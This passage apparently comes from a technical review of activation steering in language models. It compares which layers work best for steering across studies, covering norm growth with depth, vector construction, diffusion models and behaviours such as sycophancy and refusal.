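The restarts may also have little to do with the layers above the edit. McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy of the model the opening of an off-topic answer and let it continue. It restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, while the steered model restarted in 2–3% on the same questions. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% of the steered model's. Reading the off-topic text was enough to cause a restart, so later layers did not have to detect the vector.

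The improvement after a restart is harder to explain. In another test, the researchers scored the relevance of the steered model's text. It scored 8.7 with no on-topic text to continue from, 30.4 after an on-topic passage written without steering, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest could come from later layers counteracting the vector, or from the wording of the correction, which may keep the model on topic better than an ordinary passage does.

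Switching off 26 SAE features associated with self-correction lowered the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, while switching off matched random features didn't lower the rate of successful corrections. The model's internal processing therefore contributes to the restarts. But the experiment doesn't compare layers, so the explanation for layer 33 remains a hypothesis.

### Activations grow with depth

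The residual stream accumulates each layer's output. *Angular Steering* (2025) found that the length of activations grows exponentially with depth in every model tested, though at different rates even within one model family. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* explains that this growth makes it harder for later layers to change the stream's direction. Training can partly compensate by giving those layers larger weights.

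An activation's direction matters because a module rescales its input before using it, which removes most of the information about length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compared probes trained on full activations, on activations rescaled to length 1, and on the lengths alone, and concluded that activations represent concepts mainly through direction. The angle by which a steering vector turns an activation is therefore a sensible measure of the vector's strength.

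If the vector is at right angles to the activation, the angle is

angle = arctan(length of αv / length of h)

The table applies this to an earlier layer where h has length 20 and a later one where it has length 100:

| Length of h | Angle when αv has length 5 | Angle when αv has length 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (earlier layer) | 14° | 51° |
| 100 (later layer) | 3° | 14° |

A researcher who adds a vector of length 5 at every layer might reject the later layer only because the vector barely changed the activation there. With a length of 25, the researcher might reject the earlier layer because the vector turned the activation so far that it ruined the text. Using the same length at every layer can therefore favour either layer, depending on the length chosen.

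Mean-difference vectors may avoid some of this problem because they can also grow with depth. If the average difference between true and false answers grew from 5 at an intermediate layer to 25 at a late one while activations grew from 20 to 100, α = 1 would turn the activation by 14° at both layers. *Angular Steering* reports that activations for harmful and harmless prompts move apart with depth, but that the feature separating them is strongest at an intermediate layer and slightly weaker later. The vectors may therefore grow more slowly than the activations. CAA's constant multiplier probably still disadvantages late layers, but less than a constant length would.

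*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) solves the problem by setting the strength relative to the activation:

h′ = h + α × (length of h) × u

where u is the steering vector rescaled to length 1. An α of 0.25 then turns the activation by 14° at any layer, as long as u is at right angles to it. The researchers tried values of α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

Growth can't explain the whole disadvantage of late layers. Training can lengthen a vector where necessary, yet trained vectors still did worse at the later layers in AxBench, and Cai and colleagues found that longer training didn't close the gap. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) tested different strengths at each layer and excluded those that made the text less fluent. For corrigibility, hallucination and sycophancy in a Qwen model, the best layers were still between 14 and 18, not among the late ones. Researchers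 could measure how much growth matters by running the same sweep with a fixed vector length and then with a relative strength, and checking whether the best layer changes.

### Averaged vectors need examples that agree

An averaged vector works well only where the contrastive pairs differ in similar ways, which LayerNavigator's consistency term measures. A trained vector doesn't depend on this similarity, which is probably why trained edits often worked at random attention heads where averaged vectors had failed.

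AxBench, by Wu and colleagues, compares averaged and trained vectors on the same models, layers and concepts. The averaged vectors lost more of their score than the trained ones when steering moved to the later layer. But AxBench tested only two layers per model, so it can't show whether the two kinds of vector also have different best layers.

How researchers choose the layer can also favour one kind of vector. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* steers a block of five neighbouring layers because the effect was spread across them. The researchers chose the block by testing mean-difference vectors, and they note that this slightly favours those vectors in their later comparison. Cao and colleagues trained BiPO's vectors at CAA's best layer, so any such bias worked against their own method.

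The tokens that the researcher averages over also matter. *Sweep Less, Steer More* computed vectors from the whole response, from the prompt alone, and from the last token. For each version, it compared the layers where steering worked best with the layers where d′, the separation between the two classes, was highest. With whole-response vectors, these were mostly the same layers. With last-token vectors, the layers with the highest d′ were mostly much farther from the best layers for steering. In Qwen, d′ was highest at layers 24–30 for the three behaviours that steering controlled best at layers 14–18.

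The models and behaviours were the same, so this change must have come from how the researchers built the vector. That difference may also explain why Hundia and colleagues found d′ reliable while choosing layers by separation alone worked badly in Qwen-3B. With vectors built from the prompt alone, the highest d′ in each model was between 15.6 and 29.3. LayerNavigator's discriminability score would be above 0.98 for any value in that range, so it would barely differ between such layers.

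### The best layer to read and the best layer to steer

Even with a good vector, the layer where the two classes separate best may not be the best layer to steer. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) tested three multimodal models. Probes were most accurate at relative depths of 29%, 81% and 100%, while steering worked best between 48% and 74%. That steering range spans about a quarter of a model's depth, or eight layers in a 32-layer model, though the paper describes it as narrow and stable across architectures. Three models are too few to establish a general rule.

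Some methods already choose the layer to steer and the layer to read activations from separately, so the two can differ. Learn to Steer, for example, computes a new vector for each prompt. Gadgil and colleagues first swept all the layers to find the best one to steer. They then ran a second sweep to find the layer whose activations best predicted the vector's direction, training a new network for each candidate.

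Another idea is that steering works best at layers where a concept lines up with the model's word scores. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) looked for this alignment in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. For one family of concepts, a nonlinear probe was more than 90% accurate at layer 5. But the logit lens, which turns activations directly into word scores, scored zero for every family up to layer 15, then improved sharply between layers 18 and 24. If steering depends on this alignment, it should work best in the last third of the model.

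AxBench found the opposite in a Gemma 2 model of the same size, where steering at layer 10 worked better than at layer 20 with all four kinds of vector. The two studies used different concepts, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But they suggest that a vector doesn't have to favour the right words at the layer where the researcher adds it, because later layers can convert it into word scores.

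### Two diffusion models with the same architecture

Llama and Qwen models differ in architecture, data and training, so comparing them can't show which of these differences changes which layer is best. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) used a more closely matched pair, MDLM and SEDD. Both are diffusion language models with 124 million parameters, 12 layers and the GPT-2 architecture, and both were trained on the same web text. They differ mainly in their training objective. MDLM was trained to fill in masked tokens, while SEDD was trained to estimate how much more likely one version of a text is than another.

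To steer sentiment, Zhou and colleagues compared SAE features in positive and negative film reviews and selected 50 at each layer. They shifted these features at three neighbouring layers, using strengths from −3 to 3 and generating 512 texts at each strength. The table shows the change in the share of positive texts between strengths −3 and 3, in percentage points. Layers are numbered from 0 to 11.

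| Layers steered | MDLM | SEDD |
|---|---|---|
| 5–7 | 74.2 | 38.8 |
| 7–9 | 70.3 | not reported |
| 8–10 | 62.1 | 90.8 |
| 9–11 | 59.8 | not reported |

Steering MDLM worked best at the middle layers, while steering SEDD worked much better at the later layers. In MDLM, sentiment probes were most accurate at layer 8, but their accuracy barely changed between layers, from 82.7% at layer 5 to 84.7% at layer 8 and 84.4% at layer 11. In SEDD, probe accuracy peaked at 83.2% in the last layer.

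Zhou and colleagues suggest that steering works best in MDLM's middle layers because a change there passes through more later layers, which amplify it. But SEDD has just as many layers left after each edit and shows the opposite pattern, so the number of remaining layers can't be the whole explanation. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training objective determines which layers are best to steer.

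That is plausible, but a comparison of only one model of each kind can't establish it. Different teams built MDLM and SEDD, so their training may have differed in more than the objective. Two models trained with the same objective might differ too. For SEDD, the paper reports only two sets of layers and one attribute.

Part of SEDD's gap may also come from steering strength, since its supposedly worse layers could still control the output when steered more strongly. In their main experiments, Zhou and colleagues steered SEDD at layers 5–7 so that both models used the same layers. With fewer features but strengths of up to 20, constant steering raised classifiers' average confidence that the text had the wanted sentiment, topic or style from 33% to 98%. The text also became less natural, with perplexity rising from 48 to 84.

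Two larger diffusion models complicate the conclusion further. LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, was trained to fill in masked tokens, like MDLM, but steering had the strongest effect at layer 26 of 32, a relative depth of 84%. Its most distinctive individual features were at layer 14. Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned from Qwen2.5, has the same kind of objective, and steering had the strongest effect at layer 17 of 28 for sentiment and layer 23 for topic. The training objective may influence where steering works, but it clearly doesn't determine the best depth.

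### Models that respond at no layer

Sometimes no layer works. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three existing methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods capture a task, such as naming a country's capital, from examples in a prompt. One sums the average outputs of selected attention heads into a function vector and adds it to the residual stream at one layer. The other replaces the stream at one layer with a task vector, which is its state from a prompt that contains examples. If either method works, the model can do the task without seeing the examples.

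Da Silva and colleagues tried every layer on 11 tasks and compared the best result with the model's accuracy when its prompt contained five examples. The table shows how often each method reached at least 90% of that accuracy:

| Method | Combinations of model and task that reached 90% |
|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 20% |
| Function vectors, best strength and number of heads | 52% |
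| Task vectors | 35% |

The best layer varied widely between models and between tasks, and some models didn't respond to steering at any layer. Task vectors often worked well at their best layer but poorly on average across layers. The percentages are somewhat optimistic because they use each combination's highest score, and the function vectors had only 50 test examples per task.

The third method, DoLa, tries to improve factual accuracy by comparing the next-token probabilities at the last layer with those at an earlier one. On TruthfulQA, it raised LLaMA-7B's MC1 from 26% to 32%. It made no difference to most other models and lowered Qwen 2 72B's score from 44% to 39%. Trying different ranges of layers hardly changed these results. In the models Da Silva and colleagues examined, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers began to rise at the same layer, so an earlier layer offered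 little useful contrast.

The study shows convincingly that a good layer in one model may fail in another, but its explanations for this remain conjecture. It found no clear relationship between how well steering worked and the number of layers, the type of attention, the activation function or several other architectural features. Another suspected cause was the second stage of pretraining that many recent models go through, but in OLMo, an open model with public checkpoints, the answer probabilities rose in much the same way before and after that stage.

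The exact point within a layer where a change is added can matter too. In one informal experiment on Llama and Gemma, researchers measured how fine-tuning changed a model's activations and added that change to the original model, one layer at a time. They then checked whether the original model's word probabilities moved closer to those of the fine-tuned model. Adding the change between attention and the FFN had an effect at many of Llama's layers, especially in the middle, but had little effect in Gemma after the first layer. When they added it after the FFN instead, it had an effect in Gemma's middle layers as well.

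If a sweep tested Gemma only before the FFN, almost all of its layers would wrongly appear useless for steering. Moving the edit within the same model is a reasonably controlled test, and it suggests that something in Gemma's FFN blocks the change, though it is unknown what. The two models use different activation functions, but the terms through which these should affect the change were of similar size in both.

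### The behaviour and the measure

The best layer can also vary with the behaviour, even for the same model and method. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, CAA worked best in Llama 2 at layer 11 for survival instinct, layer 12 for sycophancy, and layer 13 for the other five behaviours. These layers are close enough that one would probably work for all seven behaviours.

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) found much larger differences. It restricts steering to directions in which the curvature of the model's loss is low, and selects the layer with the lowest anti-steer rate, the share of cases in which steering has the opposite of its intended effect. The table gives the best layer for each task, with that rate in brackets:

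| Task | Qwen | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 21 (0%) | 16 (50%) | 15 (47%) |
| Sycophancy | 14 (50%) | 14 (25%) | 19 (59%) |
| Toxicity | 10 (36%) | 20 (63%) | 21 (66%) |
| Refusal | 20 (71%) | 10 (31%) | 8 (25%) |

In Qwen, the best layer for steering toxicity is 10 and the best for refusal is 20. In Llama and Mistral, the best layer for toxicity is later than the best for refusal. If these results are reliable, the best layer depends on both the behaviour and the model, so finding it for one behaviour in one model does not reliably predict it for another behaviour or model.

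But in half of the 12 cases, even the best layer steered the wrong way at least 50% of the time. When steering fails this often, the layer with the lowest failure rate may be best only by chance. The paper suggests that different behaviours become distinguishable from superficial features at different depths. This could explain why tasks differ within one model, but not why the order of toxicity and refusal reverses between models.

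The measure's effect on the best layer is harder to isolate, because studies that use different measures usually differ in other ways. There are still good reasons to expect an effect. TruthX's gains in MC1 and in True\*Info were almost unrelated across 13 models. The Qwen-3B result in the table may also come from removing a bias towards "Yes" or "No", which would probably improve written answers much less.

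To test this, researchers could score the same sweep on both multiple-choice questions and written answers and compare the two best layers.
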